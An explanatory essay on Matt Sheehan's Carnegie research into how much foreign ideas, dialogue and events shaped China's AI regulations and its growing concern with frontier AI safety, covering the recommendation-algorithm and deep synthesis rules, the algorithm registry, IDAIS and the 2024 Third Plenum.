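# Matt Sheehan and Carnegie on foreign influence in China's AI safety views

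## Matt Sheehan's work and the kinds of foreign influence in question

Matt Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and studies how China develops and regulates artificial intelligence. Since 2021 China has issued some of the world's first binding rules on AI. More recently its leading scientists, and then the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), have begun to discuss frontier AI safety, which is work on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help in making weapons of mass destruction. Some Western scientists had warned of such risks for years, which raises the question of whether their Chinese counterparts took the concern from abroad, picked it up in meetings with foreigners, or came to it by themselves. Sheehan has never published a single thesis on that question. He addresses it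 in parts of papers he wrote for other purposes, so it is important to distinguish what he says from what one can infer from it.

Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, at one point as the World Post's first China correspondent, and later led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* profile. He reads, writes and speaks Mandarin. With Scott Singer, another Carnegie fellow, he directs a project on China's AI industry, AI governance, and rivalry and contacts with the United States. The project draws on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, according to Carnegie's *China AI Initiative* page.

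Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called his method reverse engineering. He splits the finished text of a regulation into terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each back towards its origin through the "policy funnel", his four-layer model of how an issue becomes a rule. For the sequel, Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, searched state media for the earliest uses of a term and treated the number of later uses as a rough proxy for the Party's interest. He read the screenshots in a user manual for the government's algorithm registry to learn what companies must disclose in private. He also talked with advisers who had helped to draft the rules. Most drafting happens out of public view, so his research relies heavily on these conversations, which readers cannot check because he does not name the advisers.

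### The publications

Sheehan announced the series as three papers. In the second he still promised a third, on the debates behind China's 2023 regulation of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), which seems never to have appeared. *About Matt*, a personal page with a selection of his work, lists the second paper but no third. The nearest substitute is a short passage in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a later history of Chinese AI policy. It describes how Chinese scholars and companies pressed regulators to soften a very strict draft of April 2023, and how the regulators adopted many of the experts' suggestions in the final version that July. Sheehan has not traced this regulation in the same depth as its two predecessors, although it has the plainest foreign trigger of the three, the American product ChatGPT.

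From August 2024, the work shifts from regulation towards catastrophic risk. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, gathered signs that Chinese scientists and officials had begun to share concerns about such risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is about the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Sheehan did not co-write it, but it belongs to the same body of Carnegie research. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, then analysed a Chinese framework that sets out nearly thirty AI risks, with countermeasures.

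In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes talks between the two countries. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report how Chinese officials, media and policy advisers reacted to American calls to slow AI development.

| Published | Authors and title | Subject and main material |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | Sheehan, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* | Overview of the rules and the policy funnel; texts of regulations, conversations with Chinese policy actors |
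| 27 February 2024 | Sheehan, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* | Origins of the first two binding rules; state media, technical documents, drafting advisers |
| 27 August 2024 | Sheehan, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* | Concern about catastrophic risk; research papers, public statements, Party documents |
| 16 June 2025 | Singer and colleagues, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* | How CnAISDA came about |
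| 17 July 2025 | Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* | Swings between control and growth since 2017; policy documents, economic data |
| 16 October 2025 | Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0; its text and a Chinese expert's commentary |
| 23 July 2026 | Sheehan, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* | Policy argument for limited exchange on safety |
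| 19 November 2026 | Sheehan and Zhuang, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* | Reactions to American proposals; Chinese media, conversations with policy advisers |

### One word for safety and security

Signs of concern about AI in Chinese documents can be hard to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", depending on the context. In 2019 a technical committee that worked for China's internet regulator took up "content security" (内容安全), which largely meant using AI to detect illegal or harmful material online. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, in a passage that also dealt with disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. The Party's own English translation uses "safety" there, and Sheehan takes the passage to refer to large-scale threats to the public, though he adds that the Party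 did not say which risks it meant. He writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear.

The ambiguity makes simple counts of the word nearly useless as evidence. Singer and Sheehan note that before late 2022, even "AI safety" in China largely meant control of content. A Chinese rule that requires an *anquan* assessment may therefore have nothing to do with the risks that worry Western safety researchers.

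Who is using the word also matters. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), founded in 2014 mainly to regulate online content, drafted the country's first binding AI rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) deals mainly with research and development, and an expert committee attached to it wrote early, non-binding AI ethics principles. The CCP leadership, meaning Xi Jinping and the Party's top bodies, sets the direction of policy and has the final say, though in 2023 Sheehan found no sign that Xi was directing the details of AI rules. When the MOST committee wrote in 2021 that AI should always stay under human control, Sheehan did not take this as the leadership's view.

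### Three kinds of influence and three effects

"Foreign influence" on these people and institutions can mean several things. One is the spread of foreign ideas, in which Chinese actors read and adapt concepts, research or rules from abroad, whether or not they meet the people who wrote them. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it moved so slowly that they had to write their own first rules without it.

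International dialogue is narrower. It covers organised exchange between Chinese and foreign participants, either between governments, as when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, or in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of experts to discuss policy. The latter include the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023. Ideas spread through such meetings, but also through journals and newspapers, so a Chinese scientist who cites a Western paper may have read it without any dialogue being involved.

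Foreign events can also change what Chinese officials do without anyone abroad persuading them. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 convinced Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind. American controls on the export of advanced chips, imposed a month earlier, seemed to threaten the country's ability to catch up. Singer and Sheehan count both among the pressures that led Beijing to relax its approach to AI regulation, so foreign influence can lead to less caution as well as more.

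These kinds of influence can overlap in a single text. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter chip controls on China. Its ideas entered a Chinese debate in which much of the tech and policy community was sceptical and some influential advisers were interested. Its publication was also an event, to which the foreign ministry and state media responded harshly. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that this response was overwhelmingly about what Amodei had said of China and hardly about the pace of AI.

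The effects of foreign influence also need separating, since it may show in what Chinese experts say, what officials believe, or what rules require. Expert opinion is the easiest to observe because scientists publish papers and sign statements. Rules are public and dated, but officials' beliefs are much harder to determine. In his newsletter post *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan discusses Chinese fears of unemployment and attributes them to high-level CCP officials only with the hedge "as best as we can tell".

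Three kinds of influence and three effects make nine possible pairings, and each needs its own evidence. For example, China sent a vice minister to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it signed the closing declaration on risks from frontier AI. The meeting therefore had some effect on what the Chinese state was willing to sign. But the signature does not show that Chinese leaders believed in the risks. Sheehan observes that they had another good reason to sign, since Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would shut them out of international AI governance. The meeting also did not change any rules, because the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories.

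### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of evidence could link a foreign source to one of these effects: testimony from people who drafted a rule, wording traceable from one text to another, and the chronological order of events. Sheehan's study of the first regulations includes examples of each, and they vary considerably in strength.

Sheehan's best testimony about influence concerns a domestic source. China's 2021 regulation of recommendation algorithms protects workers whose schedules and pay are set by an algorithm, an unusual concern for an internet regulator. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that these protections were prompted by a 2020 exposé on food-delivery riders in the Chinese magazine *Renwu* and the public outcry that followed. He has no such direct testimony for a foreign source. The closest case is the algorithm registry, a database in which Chinese companies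 must file information about certain algorithms. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and the public parts of the two systems look alike. But the CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, a Chinese legal scholar had called for an algorithm registry in 2016, and the Chinese state has long registered many things, even the colour of each car. Sheehan says only that New York may have been an inspiration. That seems right, because the expert's comment is good evidence that the drafters had access to the idea but rather poor evidence that it determined what they did.

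Wording is most useful for tracing influence when the term is rare. China's 2022 rules on AI-generated media use the term "deep synthesis", whereas a Party directive two years earlier used "deepfakes". State media had never used "deep synthesis" before May 2020, when the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent proposed it as a more neutral name. The link to Tencent is fairly convincing, though Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. A common phrase such as "human control" cannot be traced this way, because people in many countries use it.

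Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for proving them. Regulators signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted them. But IDAIS first met less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and any rise in Chinese concern during 2024 followed both, so timing alone cannot show which of them, if either, caused it.

All of these tests are easiest to apply to a finished rule, which puts Sheehan's method at a disadvantage on frontier AI safety. As late as October 2025, Sheehan and Singer described control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI regulations. The framework they were analysing discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is not binding. Most of the evidence on catastrophic risk therefore comes from speeches, research papers and advisory documents, which show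 a fair amount about what Chinese experts think but much less about why they came to think it.

### The authors' own part in dialogue

Carnegie's publications carry a notice that it takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the findings belong to Sheehan and his co-authors, who are themselves involved in the exchanges in question. His co-author Singer convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. Carnegie also lists convening American, Chinese and other participants as one of the initiative's main activities, alongside research.

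This probably helps the research, because people who regularly meet Chinese policy advisers can ask them about things that no document would reveal. It also gives the authors a reason to think well of dialogue, so their recommendations for more of it call for some caution. Their evidence for domestic causes is somewhat more persuasive because it runs against that interest. In July 2026 Sheehan argued for both official and Track II talks between the two countries, and wrote in the same article that the most important decisions on AI safety "will be made within the two countries, not between them".

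## How China's first AI rules were made, and what came from abroad

China's regulation of recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. It requires companies to spread "positive energy", lets users switch off personalised feeds, restricts price discrimination, and protects the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms. This odd mixture suggested to Sheehan that each provision might have its own history, so he reverse-engineered them one at a time to look for it.

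One of them begins with the term in the regulation's title, "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐). Between 2014 and 2016, the term appeared in state media only once every couple of months, in articles on business and technology. It became more common from late 2016. Many of the new articles discussed risks, and several attacked one news app. The search thus traced the regulation back to the dispute over that app.

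### The policy funnel

Sheehan arranges such findings in four layers. The first, real-world roots, is the economic, political, social and technological conditions that create the need for a policy and limit what it may cost. The second is Xi Jinping's worldview and CCP ideology, which shape whether officials see a change in the world as a problem. In the third, the world of ideas, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over remedies. In the fourth, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of these remedies into binding text. The order is loose, and Sheehan writes that regulations "pinball" back and forth between the layers. He adds that most of the activity on AI has taken place in the last two.

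This account gives Xi a smaller role than many foreign observers assume. He has managed some policies closely, including the Covid lockdowns and the crackdown on private tutoring. Sheehan's evidence that AI is different is mostly a lack of signs that Xi was involved. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but have not done so for these regulations, and the texts lack the uncompromising tone of his usual interventions. Xi could have intervened in private, but many provisions can be traced to academics and think tanks, which would be surprising if the text had come from the top. Sheehan still held this view in an April 2026 podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, where he said that scholars, bureaucrats and companies fill in the details within limits the leadership accepts.

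The CAC has long experience of controlling online content but less expertise in the technical and legal side of AI, so the bureau leading on a regulation holds informal conversations and workshops, commissions reports, and sometimes asks outside experts to draft passages. The bureau sends its draft to the other CAC bureaus and then to other ministries, releases it for public comment, and consults the ministries again before publication. Ministries that co-sign can add their own concerns. The antitrust authority joined the recommendation rules at the final stage, and Sheehan thinks it most likely asked for the new ban on monopolistic uses of algorithms. Ideas from a foreign rule can enter at any of these stages if just one participant knows about it, usually without leaving a public record.

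### Toutiao and the control of news

State media attacked Toutiao, an app launched in 2012 by ByteDance, the Chinese company that later created TikTok. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. Its algorithm chose stories to match each reader's tastes. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the company should not instil values in its users and did not need an editor-in-chief. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the CCP's main newspaper, insisted in an editorial that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

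The newspaper returned to the subject in July 2017 with "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". The China Media Project, a research group that translated the article, suspected that the authorities were worried about readers using such apps to screen out official messages. The newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms again on three consecutive days that September. Laskai's account of this campaign in *Arguing with Robots* agrees with Sheehan's. A Chinese friend told Laskai that the best thing about Toutiao was that it filtered out state media. Laskai also points out that the government had published a plan to lead the world in AI two months before the September attacks, and that companies working on face and speech recognition were winning state contracts. So officials objected to a product that weakened the Party's hold on the news, not to AI in general.

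Sheehan explains the conflict similarly. Since 1949 the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing a story, but Toutiao let an algorithm choose. Officials summoned the company's managers, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the subjects that needed regulation, and the CAC published its draft rules in August 2021.

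This sequence of events can be explained without a foreign cause, though some of the critics' vocabulary came from abroad. The second of the September articles accused the apps of shutting readers in an "information cocoon", which TechNode's *Chinese state media criticizes AI driven news distribution naming Toutiao* (2017) reported as a complaint about echo chambers. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a commentary by the Chinese IT professional Xiong Jie translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the idea to *Infotopia*, a 2006 book by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The newspaper thus used an American concept to express a Party grievance. It could probably have made its case without the concept, since the other two articles based their criticism on vulgar content and copyright.

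Foreign ideas may have mattered more for the rights the regulation gives users. In the commentary CSIS translated, Xiong writes that people outside China had already proposed algorithm audits, ethics reviews and an off switch, but that the large international internet companies had never put them into practice. Xiong does not claim that the CAC's drafters took these measures from foreign proposals, so the commentary shows only that the ideas were circulating.

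### Delivery riders and Article 20

Advisers told Sheehan that Article 20 of the regulation, which protects workers, originated with the *Renwu* exposé. By their account, it was a quick reaction to a scandal. By 2020, about six million people delivered restaurant meals in China, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms had cut both the time allowed for deliveries and riders' pay. In September 2020, *Renwu* described how riders ran red lights to meet the deadlines and how some of them died.

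Readers were furious, and state media joined the criticism. The government had resisted pressure from the riders themselves, and police had often detained their strike leaders, but it did respond to public anger. The CAC is especially alert to such anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one, and the CAC released its draft rules in August.

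Sheehan is not quite consistent about when Article 20 entered the text. In one passage he discusses it among the additions made between the draft and the final version, but in another he places it in the August draft. The second is probably right. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), a translation of the final rules, lists changes from the draft that include new protections for the elderly but none for workers. If Article 20 was already in the draft, the CAC had decided to protect the riders before it asked the public for comments, which fits what the advisers said.

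The regulation also has a remote link to American anthropology. The *Renwu* article drew on Chinese sociologists, among them Sun Ping, who had spent years surveying riders. These sociologists often cited American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who developed the concept of "algorithms as culture". But the fieldwork, the article, the outcry and the decision to act were all Chinese, and the knowledge that riders were dying came from the riders themselves.

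### From deepfakes to deep synthesis

American sources played a larger part in the early history of the 2022 rules on AI-generated media. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone on Reddit who, in late 2017, put celebrities' faces onto performers in pornographic films. The first article about deepfakes in Chinese state media, published in August 2018, reported on an American military research project to detect fake videos. Almost all the early state media articles on the subject cited American research, and one newspaper cited an explanatory video by Carnegie, where Sheehan now works. The journalists named their sources, so these are clear cases of foreign ideas spreading through reading.

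But the regulators acted only after a Chinese video went viral. In February 2019 a user called Face Change Bro swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. Two months later a committee of the legislature proposed to ban the use of such techniques to infringe people's rights over their own likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC soon issued rules that required labels on false video and audio made with deep learning. Sheehan considers the rules "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao.

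Chinese readers could learn about deepfakes from American research six months before the first domestic scandal, but officials acted only after it. The research may have helped officials understand the problem faster once they had to deal with it. This influence affected how well prepared they were, but probably not whether they acted.

Tencent's research institute proposed the name "deep synthesis" in May 2020. Tencent owned streaming platforms, a film studio and successful online games, all of which could use AI-generated media, so it had reason to fear heavy regulation. In its report, the institute called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for the whole technology and warned governments not to regulate in haste. The report also had a substantial section on American and European bills against deepfakes, so Chinese policymakers could learn about foreign law from a company with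 an interest in how they used it.

The CAC adopted Tencent's term in its January 2022 draft, so a Chinese company's term replaced an American one in a debate that had begun with American sources. Sheehan thinks Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for the term, or regulators may have picked it up from general use. He also suggests that Tencent's report may have partly backfired. To show how useful the technology could be, Tencent had included many kinds of generated media besides face swaps, and the regulation ended up covering them too, even AI-written text. But regulators may have intended a wide scope from the start.

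### The algorithm registry

Sheehan gives one possible Chinese source and one possible American source for the algorithm registry. The Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Liu argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. The CAC also had some experience with registries, because it had set up a registration system for blockchains in 2019.

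New York City's directory, the possible American source, came up during the CAC's consultations, closer to the drafting than Liu's proposal of five years earlier. Still, Sheehan introduces it with "it is also possible", and comparing the two systems does not settle whether China drew on it. Both describe in simple terms what an algorithm is for and how it works, but New York lists algorithms that public agencies use, for example to assess teachers, so that citizens can monitor their government. China's registry covers private companies, and most of what they file goes only to the state.

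The registry also looks similar to other foreign systems. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) compared it with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of recommendation algorithms, and with model cards. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had proposed model cards as short summaries of an AI model's performance and limitations. Sheehan and Du offered both as parallels and did not suggest that the CAC had copied either. If three foreign systems resemble the registry, its resemblance to any one of them is weak evidence that it was based on that system.

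New York may have contributed the idea of a public list, but its list has no counterpart to the power China's registry has since gained. After the generative AI rules of 2023, regulators began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security, and Sheehan concluded that registration had come to work more like licensing. His conclusion is disputed. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts his view with that of Angela Huyue Zhang, another scholar of Chinese AI policy, who cites lawyers' observations that many companies now only have to register their security assessments. A draft standard from October 2023, which gives an idea of what officials wanted to check, would have required models to give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of prompts on sensitive subjects such as ideology and politics.

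### How much foreign influence the cases show

Sheehan concludes that foreign debates informed the ideas under discussion throughout the making of both regulations. He considers Chinese regulators' willingness to learn from any country, friendly or not, a real advantage. He also sees it as long-standing, since Chinese scholars had earlier engaged deeply with Eastern European economists and Japanese industrial planners. He writes that this willingness gives Americans "a channel for engagement and even influence".

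The example of the European Union's AI Act suggests some limits to that channel. The Act is a single law for all uses of AI, whereas China wrote separate rules for particular applications. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy actors had hoped to learn from the Act before writing their own rules, and that they described going first as an added difficulty. But their reasons for regulating were strong enough that they did not wait for a foreign model.

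Sheehan calls global leadership in AI governance a "nice-to-have" for China rather than a main reason for its regulations. He bases this on his conversations with policy actors and on the rules themselves. China began with recommendation algorithms, which received little attention in the international debate, and its regulation on them never mentions artificial intelligence. A government that wanted to lead that debate would hardly have made those choices.

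Reverse engineering starts from the final text, so it can easily miss foreign ideas that officials considered and rejected, which a full account of foreign influence would need to include. For instance, the August 2021 draft barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but Toner and colleagues note that the final version dropped this language. The ban may have been a foreign idea, since algorithmic bias was a major concern of AI ethics researchers abroad, as the model cards show, but it may equally have been a Chinese one.

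The foreign influence Sheehan documents came through newspaper articles, academic citations, a corporate report and one expert's knowledge of New York. He does not report any meeting with foreigners that changed a rule. He does say that Chinese academics often discuss policy with their counterparts abroad, so such conversations may have led to some of this reading. But his evidence that foreign ideas spread is much stronger than his evidence that international dialogue had any effect.

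These findings also don't transfer directly to frontier AI safety. Millions of Chinese people had seen news feeds, faked videos and exhausted delivery riders for themselves, which is why a video clip or a magazine article could prompt officials to act. Job losses seem to follow the same pattern. Sheehan told Differentiated Understanding he had heard from two Chinese policy people that a minor collision between a robotaxi and a pedestrian in Wuhan made the government take the issue more seriously. The collision came days after a taxi company's open letter about lost livelihoods. The Chinese public has seen no such incident involving loss of human control over AI. The early regulations are compatible with the view that foreign research must therefore count for more, since there is so little domestic experience to learn from, but also with the view that a government so responsive to public anger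 will give the risk little attention.

Internet regulators, legal scholars and platform companies shaped the first rules, and MOST, the ministry closest to AI research, signed neither of them. Warnings about catastrophic risk, by contrast, have come mainly from scientists. Sheehan said in the same interview that from about 2023 the leadership put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI policy so that the CAC's concern with control would not crowd out growth. He added that China still had no concrete binding rules on large-scale AI risks.

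## The 2024 essay on changing Chinese views of AI safety

In August 2024 China had no rule on catastrophic AI risk for Sheehan to reverse-engineer, so he based *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* on research papers, speeches and Party documents. He argued that leading Chinese scientists had begun to warn of catastrophic risks, and that senior academics have considerable influence on Chinese policy. Similar language then appeared in official documents, including a major policy decision by the CCP leadership in July 2024, which used it in a passage on large-scale threats to public safety. Sheehan concluded that the concern "appears to be gaining some traction" in top policy circles. He did not claim that meetings with foreigners had caused the change.

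### What the scientists said

Sheehan's first example is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The paper traced its danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that nobody can control. Sheehan quotes its warning that if an AGI improves itself until it far surpasses humans, and there are no countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". He adds that such claims were already familiar abroad, but he was struck that the last of the seven authors was Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and sits on several government advisory bodies. In 2018 Gao had led the first study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at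 the top of the Party.

The 2021 paper cited *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. It also cited a 2018 exchange on AGI in a Chinese computing journal and a 2015 newspaper article by Huang Tiejun, one of the paper's authors, on whether humans could build a "superbrain". Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Huang's article as mostly hopeful, although he was unsure "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". Logogram also found the 2021 paper muddled in places and its list of dangers close to an earlier Western one. Foreign ideas clearly shaped the paper, but its authors got them from reading, two years before IDAIS existed, and some of them had been thinking about AGI for years.

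Andrew Yao is a more prominent example. Born in China, he spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, before returning in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He mentioned AI safety in talks from about 2020, and more often and more urgently from 2023. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote him as saying at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, called at the same conference for an urgent shift of research towards safety, but Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

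Such statements could be insincere. Logogram thinks it plausible that some Chinese scientists talk about AI safety to place themselves among the world's farsighted experts. But it doubts that they do it to mislead foreigners, because most of the remarks it collected were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. That seems a good reason to take the remarks more or less at face value.

It is less clear how many people share the concern. Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students in April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking University, where Yao and Gao teach. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) last among possible causes of human extinction. About 17 percent agreed that AI could come to threaten the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. Americans in a similar survey also ranked AI last. Still, the result is a reason to read Sheehan's sentence that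 "China does indeed share these concerns" as a statement about some senior scientists. Sheehan himself notes that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research.

### From scientists to official language

Sheehan bases the next step on a difference between the two countries. Technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy, whereas Chinese executives are less eager and less able to do so, and academics make up most of the government's advisory bodies. The influence of academics is well supported for AI policy in general, since the CAC consulted professors from both universities on its regulations. The evidence is thinner for catastrophic risk. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, but it honoured his scientific career. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that "we don't really know" how well the leaders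 understand AI. He said "we have to infer" whether Yao's warnings reach them, from evidence that is at best circumstantial.

The official language goes back further than the scientists' warnings. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* notes that a 2017 state plan already called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. Sheehan thinks such phrases referred to national security and to China's control over its own technology. He finds the first hint of a different concern in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from MOST's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, which says that AI should always be "under human control". He probably gives that line slightly too much weight. It follows a list of users' rights to refuse an AI service, to leave it, and to shut the system down, and the committee said it had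 considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, so the drafters may have been thinking of overbearing apps as much as of rogue AI.

Almost the same words appear in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi introduced that October. Sheehan thought this made human control a principle of the top leadership. But the initiative lists it as one of several duties for developers, between accurate data and traceable systems, and other paragraphs defend national sovereignty and oppose "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. Two weeks after the initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Sheehan thought it was too early to tell whether China signed out of "genuine concern" or as "geopolitical maneuvering", since it feared being excluded from AI governance. His doubt applies almost as well to Xi's initiative,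 because both texts addressed foreign governments. A domestic document would be better evidence, and the Party published one in July 2024.

### The Third Plenum clause

The Third Plenum is a meeting, held about every five years, at which Party leaders set economic and social policy. The decision they adopted, the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), calls for oversight of AI safety in the last sentence of a paragraph on "public security governance", within the section on national security. Sheehan argues from this placement that the leaders had in mind dangers on the scale of industrial disasters or epidemics. He says "with confidence" that they did not mean what chatbots write, because the decision deals with generative AI elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) also lists generative AI and AI safety oversight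 separately, although it translates the latter as an "AI security supervision system".

The clause's position is more useful for ruling out some readings than for establishing what the leaders meant. It comes just after biosafety but shares a sentence with cybersecurity, so it could also be about protecting computer systems. Sheehan calls the Party's later explanations mixed. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations". An article in the *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology" and for control of large general-purpose models, which is much closer to the Western discussion. But Singer and colleagues identify its author as a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so the article is weak evidence of what the central leadership thought.

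On 9 September, less than two weeks after the essay, TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published the first version of an AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding list of risks and remedies. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) connects the framework with the plenum's call for oversight. The committee did not rule out that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It put this at the end of a long list, after risks such as leaked state secrets, racial discrimination and false information, and was also concerned about "ideological security". Loss of control had thus entered an official account of AI risk within weeks of the plenum, as one would expect from Sheehan's argument, but it had not displaced the older concern with content.

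### What the order of events implies

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Paper on the dangers of AGI | Gao Wen and six Chinese co-authors |
| September 2021 | Norm that AI stay under human control | MOST's expert committee |
| November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| June 2023 | Forum on frontier AI safety in Beijing | Chinese and Western scientists |
| July 2023 | Appeal for human control of AI at the UN Security Council | China's ambassador |
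| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping |
| October 2023 | Joint paper on extreme AI risks | Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others |
| October 2023 | First IDAIS meeting; statement published on the 31st | Chinese and Western scientists |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | China and 28 other parties |
| March 2024 | Second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing | Chinese and Western scientists |
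| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit | Companies, including China's Zhipu AI |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | CCP leadership |

IDAIS cannot have started the concern, because Gao's paper and the norm on human control both came two years before it. China's UN ambassador was already stressing human control in July 2023, according to a summary of *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023). Xi spoke on 18 October 2023, as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) confirms. The scientists' statement came out on 31 October, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) says only that they had met "earlier this month", so the meeting may have come before Xi's speech.

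Comparing the texts is more helpful than comparing the dates. The scientists at IDAIS asked governments to register powerful models, require independent audits, and shut down any system that crossed certain "red lines". They also wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Yao, Hinton and Bengio made the same demand in their joint paper. Xi's initiative includes none of these proposals. It recommends testing according to levels of risk, but that idea is too common to trace.

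Foreign experts had also addressed a Chinese audience before IDAIS, at the June 2023 forum. The forum was part of the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* lists Hinton, Tegmark and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell among the speakers. Zheng's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared by video and asked China to help shape safeguards for advanced AI. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who went to Bletchley five months later, gave one of the opening speeches. So at least one senior official had some contact with this discussion before China signed anything, though nobody has reported what he thought of it.

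Joint statements and official language on AI risk both increased from the middle of 2023. The statements may have influenced officials, but ChatGPT may have alarmed both scientists and officials, or scientists may have felt freer to sign once they saw that officials were interested. Sheehan's essay does not establish which happened, though he writes that official statements became clearer "with many of the country's elite scientists warning of these risks", which suggests that the scientists had some effect. But Yao was warning Chinese audiences before he signed anything with foreigners, so even if scientists influenced officials, dialogue with foreigners may not have been the cause.

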